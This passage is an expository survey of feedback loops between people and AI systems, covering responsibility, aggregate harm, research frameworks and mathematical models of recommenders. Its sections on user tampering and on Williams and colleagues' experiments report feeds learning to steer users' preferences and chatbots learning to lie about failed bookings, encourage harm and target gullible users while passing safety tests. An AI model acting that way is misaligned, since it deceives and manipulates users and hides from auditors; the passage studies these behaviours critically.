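People often do find someone to blame, and it may be whoever was nearest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) examined several high-profile accidents in automated systems, and the media coverage of them, to explain how this happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. Aviation is one of Elish's main examples. Automation increasingly took over pilots' work, but the focus stayed on human responsibility, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*.

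A customer service worker who approves a chatbot's draft replies could end up in the same position. At 1,200 replies in an eight-hour shift, the worker has 24 seconds for each. When a harmful reply gets through, the company can say that a human checked it. The worker must then explain the reply, despite knowing nothing about how the model was trained and having no power to change it. Matthias wanted to avoid this injustice of holding people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control.

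Users can also become the crumple zone when a company says they ignored a warning, as can parents who let a child use the app. Sometimes the nearest human does deserve blame. For example, a worker who had only ten replies to check in a day and full authority to block them would have little excuse for approving a dangerous one.

### What scale adds

A stranded executive knows that something went wrong, but a harm spread thinly over millions of users may give none of them a reason to complain. If guilt-inducing goodbyes took ten minutes a week from each of 20 million users, the total would be more than three million hours a week, but hardly anyone would complain about losing ten minutes, let alone hire a lawyer.

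Scale can also make it hard to prove who was seriously harmed. Suppose that 10 million people use a companion app, and that 2% of them would develop severe insomnia within a year without it. The app raises this to 2.1%, so there are 210,000 cases instead of 200,000. If the app prevented none, it caused 10,000, but the totals do not show which ones. For any one of the 210,000 people, the chance that the app was the cause is less than 5%. Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 210,000 would lose if they sued, including the 10,000 whom the app harmed. Strict liability would not help them, because it removes the need to prove fault but not causation.

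It can also be unclear who is entitled to an explanation. Cooper and colleagues consider a system that makes more errors for one population and then harms someone in that population. Its operator might owe an explanation to that person alone or to everyone exposed to the higher risk. A court may not recognise the harm, or may refuse to let those affected sue as a group. A chatbot that shifts votes in an election makes the problem wider, since it affects people who have never used it.

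Better records could identify some of the 10,000, for example by showing that the app kept a particular user talking until four every morning. But these conversations are private, whereas anyone can record a television advertisement and a rival can rebut it the same evening. Only the user sees the chatbot's replies, and if the influence was covert, that user is badly placed to report it. Journalists can pose as users, but their test accounts lack the months of shared history that shape a companion's replies. Publishing everyone's conversations would provide the evidence, but it would also expose the users that the evidence was meant to protect.

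A body that represents the public can act without identifying a victim. Environmental regulators can limit a factory's smoke without first proving whose asthma it caused, and a forum for AI could likewise act on a rise from 2% to 2.1%. But it would need figures that usually only the company being questioned holds. If the company supplies a summary, the forum cannot easily tell what the summary omits.

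Yet scale also weakens the excuse that nobody could have known. Matthias was right that a failure rate does not show who is responsible for one stranded executive, but when the harm is aggregate, the rate is what needs explaining. A large company can measure that rate very precisely. If it randomly divided the 10 million users between two versions of the app, the two groups' insomnia rates would typically differ by about 0.009 percentage points by chance, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points would be far too large to attribute to chance. The company may not be able to predict what the app will write to a particular user, but it could find out how many more people are losing sleep. It also has a reason not to look, because others could use the result as evidence against it.

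## Frameworks for studying people and AI as one system

An app can affect its users, and they also change the app, because their reactions become its training data. Comparing insomnia rates between two versions of the app measures only the app's effect on users. Several groups of researchers therefore propose studying people, AI systems and the platform that connects them as a single system, or human-AI ecosystem.

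### Human-AI coevolution

Pedreschi and colleagues define human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. They want a new field to study it, combining AI research with complexity science, which examines how large patterns arise from many interacting parts. They focus on recommenders, which they define broadly to include navigation apps and chatbots as well as feeds.

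Librarians, friends and television advertisements recommended things long before computers did. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI has magnified five features of recommendation:

- Pervasiveness: recommenders run on all kinds of online platforms, from shops to maps.
- Persuasiveness: detailed records of past choices let a recommender match its suggestions closely to a person's tastes. The word has a narrow meaning here, since a well-matched suggestion need not contain any argument.
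- Traceability: the platform keeps a lasting record of what it suggested and what the person chose.
- Speed: a company can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight.
- Complexity: huge numbers of users interact with huge numbers of items.

They assert these differences without measuring them against television or the press. Traceability is the one difference that could help researchers, because AI systems, unlike librarians, leave logs of the advice they give, but the companies hold most of those logs.

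The framework sorts outcomes into four levels. In an online bookshop, an individual outcome is whether a customer reads more widely, and an item outcome is whether a particular novel sells more copies. A model outcome is a change in the recommender, such as suggesting fewer titles after retraining. A systemic outcome is a change across the whole shop, such as sales concentrating on a few bestsellers.

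A system can benefit individual users but harm a community. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The detour made sense for each driver, but so many took it that residents could not get out of their driveways.

The framework also classifies research methods as empirical (using data from real users) or simulated, and as controlled or observational. This gives four kinds of study, and a finding is more convincing when several kinds support it.

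### Society-centred AI and the means of recommendation

Pedreschi and colleagues call their outlook society-centred AI. It builds on human-centred AI's concern that technology may reduce people's well-being, adding that the feedback loop between people and AI affects the well-being of whole societies. They also argue that controlling the loop requires new research methods and legal and political intervention, not just better technology.

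In the political part, Pedreschi and colleagues adapt Marx's question about who owns the means of production, asking who owns the "means of recommendation". They say a few large companies do, and that these companies tune recommenders for profit and for each user's satisfaction while neglecting common goods. They compare this to the enclosures, which turned land that English villagers had used collectively into private property. They want governments to spread the means of recommendation among many smaller companies and across society.

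That remedy does not follow from the feedback loop alone. Twenty small video apps competing for the same viewers could all train their recommenders to maximise viewing time, and each would have less money than one large company to study the effects. Changing the owner would help if the new owner had a different goal, as a public broadcaster might. Pedreschi and colleagues similarly say that recommenders aimed at shared objectives could improve society through the same loop. The goal may therefore matter more than the number of owners, but their paper offers no evidence on which matters more.

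### What the survey of recommender effects found missing

Several of the same researchers applied these categories to 144 articles on social media, online shopping, city navigation and generative AI in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024). Observational studies predominated in all four areas. Controlled experiments with real users were scarce except in online shopping, where companies want to know what causes sales and can keep the experimental groups fairly separate. Every study of generative AI was a simulation, but the survey does not cover the later trials with chatbot users.

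The largest gap was in how users' choices affect recommenders, because researchers had mostly measured the effect of recommenders on users. Outside generative AI, none of the surveyed work examined whether a model deteriorates as it is retrained. It was therefore unknown, for example, whether continual retraining makes a shop's recommender systematically avoid certain products.

Studies of radicalisation also often contradicted one another because they used different platforms, data and methods. Findings on polarisation were more consistent, but some of that agreement may come from how broad the category is. The literature contains at least twelve definitions of polarisation, and the survey put studies of fragmentation under the same heading.

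The most useful pattern in the survey is that diversity often rises for each person while falling overall. Suppose three customers each buy two books and no title sells twice, so the shop sells six titles. If a recommender leads all three to buy the same three bestsellers, each customer buys three titles instead of two, but the shop sells only three titles instead of six. Lee and Hosanagar found this pattern in a randomised experiment with online retailers. Holtz and colleagues found the reverse among about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in seventeen countries. Personalised podcast recommendations narrowed the range each person listened to but widened the range across all subscribers.

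The comparison groups may explain part of the conflict. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none at all, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared personalised suggestions with a list of the most popular podcasts. A popularity list pushes everyone towards the same shows, so almost any personalisation would spread listeners out. An experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair also used popularity as its baseline and also found that personalisation increased overall diversity. The claim that recommenders reduce diversity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what they are replacing.

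Even a randomised trial can give the wrong result when its participants influence each other. If half the users of a social network get a new feed and share what they find there, the posts also reach the control group. The two groups then look more alike than they would if they were isolated, and the trial can underestimate the feed's effect. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest drawing the two groups from separate communities, so that they influence each other less.

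### Machine behaviour and later frameworks

The coevolution framework builds on an earlier proposal to study machines much as biologists study animals. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues argued that engineers mostly test whether their AI systems perform the intended task, and that someone also needs to observe how the systems behave among people, using the experiments and statistics of the behavioural sciences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI systems that act for their users, still introduces the study of these systems' behaviour with this proposal.

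Rahwan and colleagues organise the field around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI. For a chatbot that flatters its users, mechanism concerns what happens inside the model when it produces praise, and development concerns the data and training that led to the flattery. Function concerns the purpose or consequences of the flattery, and evolution concerns the incentives that made models of this kind dominant. An engineer could fully explain the mechanism and still not know why companies keep releasing flattering chatbots.

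In this framework, the machine is the main subject and people are largely its environment, though Rahwan and colleagues also call for research on groups of people and machines. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) extends this work on groups, emphasising that many different machines interact with people and with one another, and that the collective result cannot necessarily be deduced from how each behaves alone.

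*AI Behavioral Science* divides interactions into three levels: a person with an AI system, an organisation with several people and AI systems, and an ecosystem that spans markets and societies. At each level, it examines the AI's role, such as tutor or manager, and who has the right to decide. Scientific publishing illustrates how the levels connect. AI can help a researcher write a paper and then help a journal evaluate it. If researchers expect an AI referee, they may change how they write and eventually which projects they choose, an effect that a study of the writing tool alone would miss.

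The agenda also warns of a measurement problem that *Machine behaviour* did not stress. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may update it between tests. Researchers who find a change between January and March may have tested two different versions of the model.

Physicists and game theorists approach the problem through populations. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) sets out six directions for research: cooperation in mixed groups of people and machines, machine-made culture, language, delegation to AI, how people and AI reach judgments differently, and the contest between AI developers and regulators. Its main tool is evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common. Selection works in both directions, since AI influences which ideas spread among people and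 people choose which AI models survive. Han and colleagues acknowledge that existing models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although a single company may own thousands of them. They also list connecting short experiments to long-term change as an unsolved problem.

These frameworks agree on a good deal, but some of them share authors, so their agreement is not fully independent. Iyad Rahwan co-wrote both *Machine behaviour* and the social physics paper, and Alex Pentland co-wrote both *Machine behaviour* and *Human-AI Coevolution*.

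### Institutions as information processors

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, start from institutions instead. Their March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, describes governing as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens vote, complain and petition. In the processing stage, officials, courts and legislatures turn those signals into decisions. In the feedback stage, they explain their decisions so that people can contest them and decide what to ask for next.

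The draft lists seven ways in which AI could damage this loop:

1. Belief homogenisation: many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of arguments in public debate narrows.
2. Belief reinforcement: personalised assistants agree with their users, whose views become harder to revise.
3. Congested bureaucracy: cheap AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read.
4. Epistemic flood: producing plausible content becomes much cheaper than checking and correcting it.
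5. Unauditable authority: nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision, so nobody can effectively appeal.
6. Normative centralisation: governments buy AI whose developer has already decided which requests and viewpoints are acceptable.
7. Power concentration: institutions that need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers have less reason to listen to citizens.

Several of these risks can arise even when no AI output is faulty or dishonest. Suppose a ministry verifies the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed rule. Officials have learned to read a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute with AI, officials can no longer infer this from the letter, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real citizen.

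The evidence for the seven is uneven. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. This shows how easily an office can be overwhelmed, but the activists did not use advanced AI. In January 2024, robocalls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the primary. Tracing the calls took a multistate investigation. This is direct evidence that AI can create a lot of work for people who have to check what is real, but it doesn't show how many voters stayed home. The author list includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but according to a note, only the corresponding author necessarily endorses every claim.

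| Framework | Main object of study | Particular strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coevolution (Pedreschi and colleagues) | The loop between users and recommenders | Separates four levels of outcome | Needs data that companies hold |
| Machine behaviour (Rahwan and colleagues) | The machine as an actor | Separates how a behaviour works from why it exists | Says less about how people change |
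| *AI Behavioral Science* | Interactions at three levels | Attention to roles and decision rights | Covers so much that priorities are unclear |
| Social physics (Han and colleagues) | Mixed populations over time | Pairs questions with study designs | Relies on highly simplified agents |
| Sociopolitical risks (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Public institutions | Follows effects beyond the platform | Some examples predate or do not involve modern AI |

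### One news chatbot under two frameworks

Researchers would measure different things depending on the framework they chose. In a hypothetical region of 200,000 people, many residents get their news from one chatbot. The health board proposes closing a hospital. The chatbot reports the plan accurately but usually presents it as a question of cost. Some residents then ask the chatbot to help them write to the board.

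A coevolution study would mostly examine the platform. At the individual level, researchers would count how many outlets and viewpoints each resident encountered, compared with similar residents who don't use the chatbot. At the item level, they would record which newspapers the chatbot cited and how many readers those newspapers gained or lost. At the model level, they would ask each new version the same questions about the hospital, to see whether users' ratings had strengthened the emphasis on cost. At the systemic level, they would measure how much residents' news overlapped.

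Researchers using the Toronto framework would go to the health board. For the input stage, they could compare the letters with a random survey of residents. If 80% of letters were mainly about cost, but most people surveyed cared more about the journey to the next hospital, the board would be misreading the public. For processing, they would record how many letters arrived, how many hours staff spent on them and whose letters went unread. For feedback, they would check whether the chatbot passed on the board's actual reasons, and whether residents who had believed a false rumour dropped it after a correction.

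The two studies could reach opposite conclusions. Residents might read more outlets than before, which looks healthy on the platform, while the letters they wrote with the chatbot's help all made the same argument. Or the letters might accurately reflect residents' opinions while the chatbot drove the last local newspaper out of business.

### Can acceptable outputs add up to harm?

All these frameworks share some version of the idea that studying parts separately misses what happens when they combine. For AI safety, this implies that a company could approve every reply its AI gives and still overlook a harm to society.

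That is correct as a point of logic. Suppose there are twelve sound arguments about the hospital, and the chatbot gives three to each of 1,000 users. If it picks them at random, about 250 people see each argument. If it always picks the same three, all 1,000 users see only those three. A reviewer who sees one reply cannot tell how the chatbot is choosing.

But the reviewer could ask the chatbot the same question 1,000 times and compare the answers, which would reveal the narrow choice of arguments without studying any users. Some harms that build up over many conversations are visible even in one reply, such as praise for a disastrous business plan. The claim is strongest where the harm depends on what people or institutions do next. The routes alone would not have revealed the traffic jam in Leonia, because it depended on how many drivers followed them. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from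 a set of letters how many a health board can read.

In *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, the think tank CFG argues that averages hide serious harm to particular users, because the harm depends on how a system's design, a person's vulnerability and long exposure combine. Suppose an app worsens the mood of 1% of its users by a full standard deviation (SD) and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and a trial would need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 1% in advance, a trial of only those users would need fewer than 20 people in each group. Replacing checks on single outputs with a population average would therefore still miss some harm.

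### What would make the frameworks testable

Critics can object that frameworks this broad explain any result. For example, belief homogenisation would explain chatbot users coming to think alike, and belief reinforcement would explain them drifting apart. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft of the Toronto work, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) concede that it is hard to predict which effect will dominate. Pedreschi and colleagues likewise allow that the feedback loop may amplify social problems or reduce them. CFG's argument carries a similar risk, since a small average effect can never count against it.

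A framework can be defended as a list of questions, which can't be false but can still be useful. Biologists, for example, use Tinbergen's four questions to study behavior. But a list of questions can't justify breaking up companies or restricting AI in government, because those proposals depend on particular claims about what AI does, which could be false.

The March draft makes progress by separating its two claims about belief. Homogenisation concerns the range of arguments in public, and reinforcement concerns how readily a person changes their mind in private, so both could happen together. The homogenisation claim would be weakened if people who write with the same chatbot produced as wide a range of arguments as people who write alone. The reinforcement claim would be weakened if users of an assistant with long-term memory corrected false beliefs as readily as users of one without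 it. CFG's claim becomes testable if researchers name the vulnerable group before looking at the results.

Claims about the feedback loop are harder to test. They require the records of recommendations, reactions and retraining that Pedreschi and colleagues call for, kept at every turn of the loop. Records of a user's choices alone are not enough, because they don't show whether a change came from the user or from the feed. For example, in one week a feed shows a user 20 angry videos and 80 calm ones. The user watches half of the angry videos and a quarter of the calm ones, so 10 of the 30 videos watched are angry, or 33%. The company then retrains the program, which now shows 60 angry videos and 40 calm ones. The user watches the same fraction of each kind as before, but 30 of the 40 videos watched are now angry, or 75%.

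Someone who had only the viewing history would conclude that the user had become much angrier. The record of recommendations shows that the user's habits stayed exactly the same while the feed changed. Finding out why the feed changed requires the retraining record, since engineers might have given the program a new goal that week, in which case the user's earlier choices did not cause the change.

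Even complete records leave some doubt about why a user's viewing changed. If the user had started watching 70% of the angry videos, their taste might have changed, or the retrained program might have become better at picking angry videos they liked. To separate these explanations, a company could occasionally show users a fixed set of videos that the program did not choose. It could also keep a random group of users on the old version. The company could then test a prediction precise enough to be proven wrong, such as that after ten rounds of retraining, users of the updated program will see at least 5% fewer news sources than users of the old one.

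Chatbots need a slightly different log, containing the replies, users' reactions, the conversations used in training, and each new version's answers to a fixed set of questions. An assistant with memory also adapts to its user between versions, so researchers would need to know what it had stored and when. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest that platforms could give outside researchers technical access to run such experiments. But even a platform's full records would not cover the political part of the hospital example, because the letters and the backlog are in the health board's files.

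## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback

Because platforms keep most records of the feedback loop to themselves, researchers often study it with mathematical models and simulations. They specify how people react, then work out what a system rewarded for those reactions will learn to do.

### When changing a user pays

Suppose a feed earns one point per click and shows a user one video at a time. The user clicks on 60% of the videos that match their current interests. The feed could instead show videos that steer the user towards a new interest, such as celebrity feuds. The user clicks on only 50% of these for the first three steps, but then acquires the taste and clicks on 80%. Over 20 steps, the expected totals are:

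no steering: 20 × 0.6 = 12 clicks

steering: 3 × 0.5 + 17 × 0.8 = 15.1 clicks

A system that looks only one step ahead never starts steering, because steering yields 0.5 clicks on that step, compared with 0.6 without it. A system that plans all 20 steps accepts fewer clicks at first and steers. The system must plan at least five steps ahead to choose steering, which yields 2.3 clicks over four steps, compared with 2.4 without it, but 3.1 over five steps, compared with 3.0.

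Many planning systems have no fixed last step and instead discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With these click rates, steering increases the total discounted reward once γ³ exceeds 1/3, or γ exceeds about 0.69. An engineer who raised γ from 0.6 to 0.8 to discourage clickbait could therefore cause the steering without writing any code about users' tastes.

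Because the reward counts only clicks, the totals would be the same whether the user came to love chess or later regretted the change. The example assumes that the system can discover the strategy, either by showing the unpopular videos for long enough to see the clicks recover or by learning from records of users who had already changed in this way.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give this behaviour a formal definition. They study feeds trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a program sees clicks but not the interests behind them. Two students, Alice and Bob, may click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she follows politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records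 are identical, but Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the hidden interests θ and trace this path:

A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1)

A recommendation A changes the user's interests θ, which affect the later click record S and therefore the reward R for the next recommendation. User tampering is learnable if the system can change θ and would earn more reward by doing so. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not affect θ. The 20-step planning system meets this definition, because if steering did not change the user's interests, the steering videos would always earn 0.5 clicks each and the system would keep choosing the option that earns 0.6. A feed that recommended chess puzzles to build a lasting interest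 in them would also meet the definition, which identifies influence but not whether that influence is wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a program to recommend 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They used five simulated users for the training. The strong left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Under the one built-in rule for how users changed, an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

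With left-wing users, the program recommended left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles. These got few clicks but increased the user's interest in left-wing articles, which the program recommended in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

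A much simpler program did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet the system learned to tamper every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. Whether a real feed would do the same depends on the built-in rule, which they took from research on social media users but simplified heavily.

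### Measuring and penalising preference shift

A company could remove the incentive to change users' preferences by rewarding its feed according to each user's original preferences. But a user who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting the old mix of posts. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to separate the preference changes a feed causes from those that would have happened anyway.

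They describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, u(t), and the item the user picks as another list, x(t). Engagement is u(t)·x(t), which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A policy, π, is the rule that decides what to show. The induced preference shift is the change in u while π is running, and the measure of how far it departs from an acceptable or "safe" shift is:

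D = sum over t of the expected value of [u_π(t)·x(t) − u_safe(t)·x(t)]

For example, let the two entries stand for music and outrage. A user starts at (0.8, 0.2) and moves to (0.1, 0.9) after some months of using the feed. A pure outrage video, (0, 1), now has an engagement of 0.9. Under the user's original preferences it would have been 0.2, so this video adds 0.7 to D.

Carroll and colleagues use two benchmarks for u_safe. One is the user's initial preferences, u_0. The other is the "natural" shift, u_rnd, which they define as how preferences would develop if the feed picked items at random. The penalised system then maximises

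u_π(t)·x(t) + ν₁ u_0·x(t) + ν₂ u_rnd(t)·x(t)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each benchmark. An item scores well only if the user would also have liked it without the feed's influence. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, with all three terms weighted equally.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
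| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning system earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users got nothing of value from it, judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily, because the penalty cut the planning system's engagement by about 30%, to less than the short-sighted system earned without a penalty.

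A real company cannot look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how a new policy would change them. The forecasts ranked the planning systems correctly but overestimated the worse one, giving an unpenalised system a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a forecast to choose between two feeds before release, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

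The method needs a known rule linking preferences to choices, though it tolerated some error in that rule. It also treats every departure from the benchmarks as suspect, even when a user has simply come to love opera. The simulated users became more predictable when they held certain preferences, which a planning system could exploit. According to Carroll and colleagues, nobody had yet measured in 2022 how much real feeds manipulate users in this way.

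### Interests that run away

A feed can push interests to extremes without planning to. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) write a user's interest in an item as μ(t) and ask what happens if the feed keeps showing that item. In their simplest version,

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b

where k is how strongly existing interest feeds on itself and b is a constant drift. Take a starting interest of 1 and no drift. If k is 0.1, interest reaches 6.7 after 20 showings, and it goes on growing. If k is −0.1, it falls to 0.12. The first user is getting hooked and the second is getting bored.

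For less regular users, Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first concerns weak degeneracy, in which interest eventually strays beyond any given distance from its starting point, even if it sometimes returns. This happens if, above some level of interest, each showing has some chance of raising interest further and, below that level, each has some chance of lowering it, provided a technical continuity condition also holds. The second theorem concerns strong degeneracy, in which interest goes to an extreme and never comes back. It adds two conditions: each showing changes interest by a limited amount, and the average change stays clearly upwards when interest is very high and clearly downwards when it is very low.

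Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four soon narrowed to the same few items. Even the fifth, which picked at random, let interests drift to extremes, though much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item had to appear too often. But a little random noise made a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's interests push them to extremes faster, because it found, by chance, items that hooked the user more quickly.

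The theorems cover a single user whose interest in one item does not affect their interest in any other. They also do not establish whether k is positive for angry videos. That fact is decisive, and only evidence about people can establish it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Chatbot developers can train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The same Llama model played the users in three of the four settings, and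 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in the fourth.

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to give it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
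- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. It also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot did not need to plan ahead as the planning feed did. In the therapy setting, for instance, it exploited a wish that the user already had. When Williams and colleagues rewarded it over up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

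The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful replies. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It could also target them when their descriptions differed from other users' in ways that didn't hint at gullibility. Such targeting is hard to catch. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of missing all of them.

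Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, and both mostly failed. They first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that got through.

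Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the trained chatbots. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those before training.

The experiments involved no real users, and the simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers instructed them to. The 2% is therefore an assumption, and the experiments don't measure how many real people would rate replies this way. They do show that a model can learn to find such people if they exist. Real users' approval can at least favour flattery, as became clear in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o.

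### Loops that run through a population

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study software that decides where to send the police. They model it as an urn with red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. They generously assume that an officer discovers crime at its true rate.

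If crime is equally common in A and B and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and early luck determines where it settles. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, a fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but in the urn model B eventually gets all the patrols.

Ignoring random variation, an urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would have to gain more than three trillion balls before B's share reached 90%. The process is faster when the program discards old records. In a simulation using data on drug crime in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two neighbourhoods, but the model converged on sending all of them there.

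The amount of crime never changes in this model, so the loop distorts only the program's estimates of crime. User tampering changes the people themselves, which makes it harder to correct. If 90% of patrols go to A, the program can discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B, which cancels the effect of the extra patrols. In the Oakland simulation, this correction brought the split close to the true rates. Including crimes that residents report also reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if reported or discovered crime does not follow actual crime, and there is good evidence that reporting is skewed.

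A feed also records reactions only to the videos it has shown. Its operator could likewise give less weight to reactions to videos that the feed shows often. That would correct the feed's estimate of what people like, but it would not undo any change in their tastes.

Opinion models focus on interactions between people. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) give each of 500 simulated people an opinion between 0 and 1. When two people meet, both adopt the average of their opinions if the distance between them, *d*, is no greater than a tolerance, ε. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. A platform picks the first person, then picks a partner with probability proportional to d^−γ, where γ (unrelated to the discount factor above) sets how strongly the platform favours pairing people with similar opinions. If γ is 0, all partners are equally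 likely. If γ is 1, someone whose opinion is 0.1 away is four times as likely to be picked as someone 0.4 away.

With a tolerance of 0.32, everyone ends up agreeing if the platform has no such preference, but at a γ of 1.6 the population usually splits into two camps. Agreement also takes longer as γ rises. With a tolerance of 0.4, the time needed grows roughly as e^(γ^3.4), so it is nearly three times as long at a γ of 1 as at 0, and about 50 times as long at 1.5. A society might therefore remain divided for years even if the model predicts eventual agreement.

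The opinion model and the tampering model make opposite assumptions about disagreement. In Sîrbu's model, meeting someone with a moderately different view always brings people closer, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, seeing the other side's articles drives them apart. A platform that showed people more opposing views would therefore reduce polarisation in the first model and increase it in the second. Further simulation could not establish which model is right.

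A few automated accounts can also shift a population's behaviour. Han and colleagues describe models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among the rest, although the benefit depends on how strongly people favour successful strategies. In an experiment with real people, a few bots that behaved randomly improved coordination across a network.

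Language models can also create a feedback loop through their training data. Suppose 1% of human texts contain a certain regional word, and a developer trains a model on 100 texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, and a model that only copies the frequencies it saw would then never write it. If the next model trains entirely on the first one's output, the word cannot come back. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. With millions of texts, chance losses matter only for rare material, but a preference for the most common phrasing can reduce variety much faster. Suppose 60% of human texts use one phrase and 40% use another, and each model writes them in proportion to the squares of their shares in its training data. The more common phrase then rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three generations.

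Fresh human text limits the decline. If half of each generation's training data still comes from people who use one phrase 60% of the time and the other 40%, the more common phrase levels off at 90% of what the models write instead of approaching 100%. This assumes that people keep writing as they did, which they may not do if chatbots influence their style.

### Simulated societies

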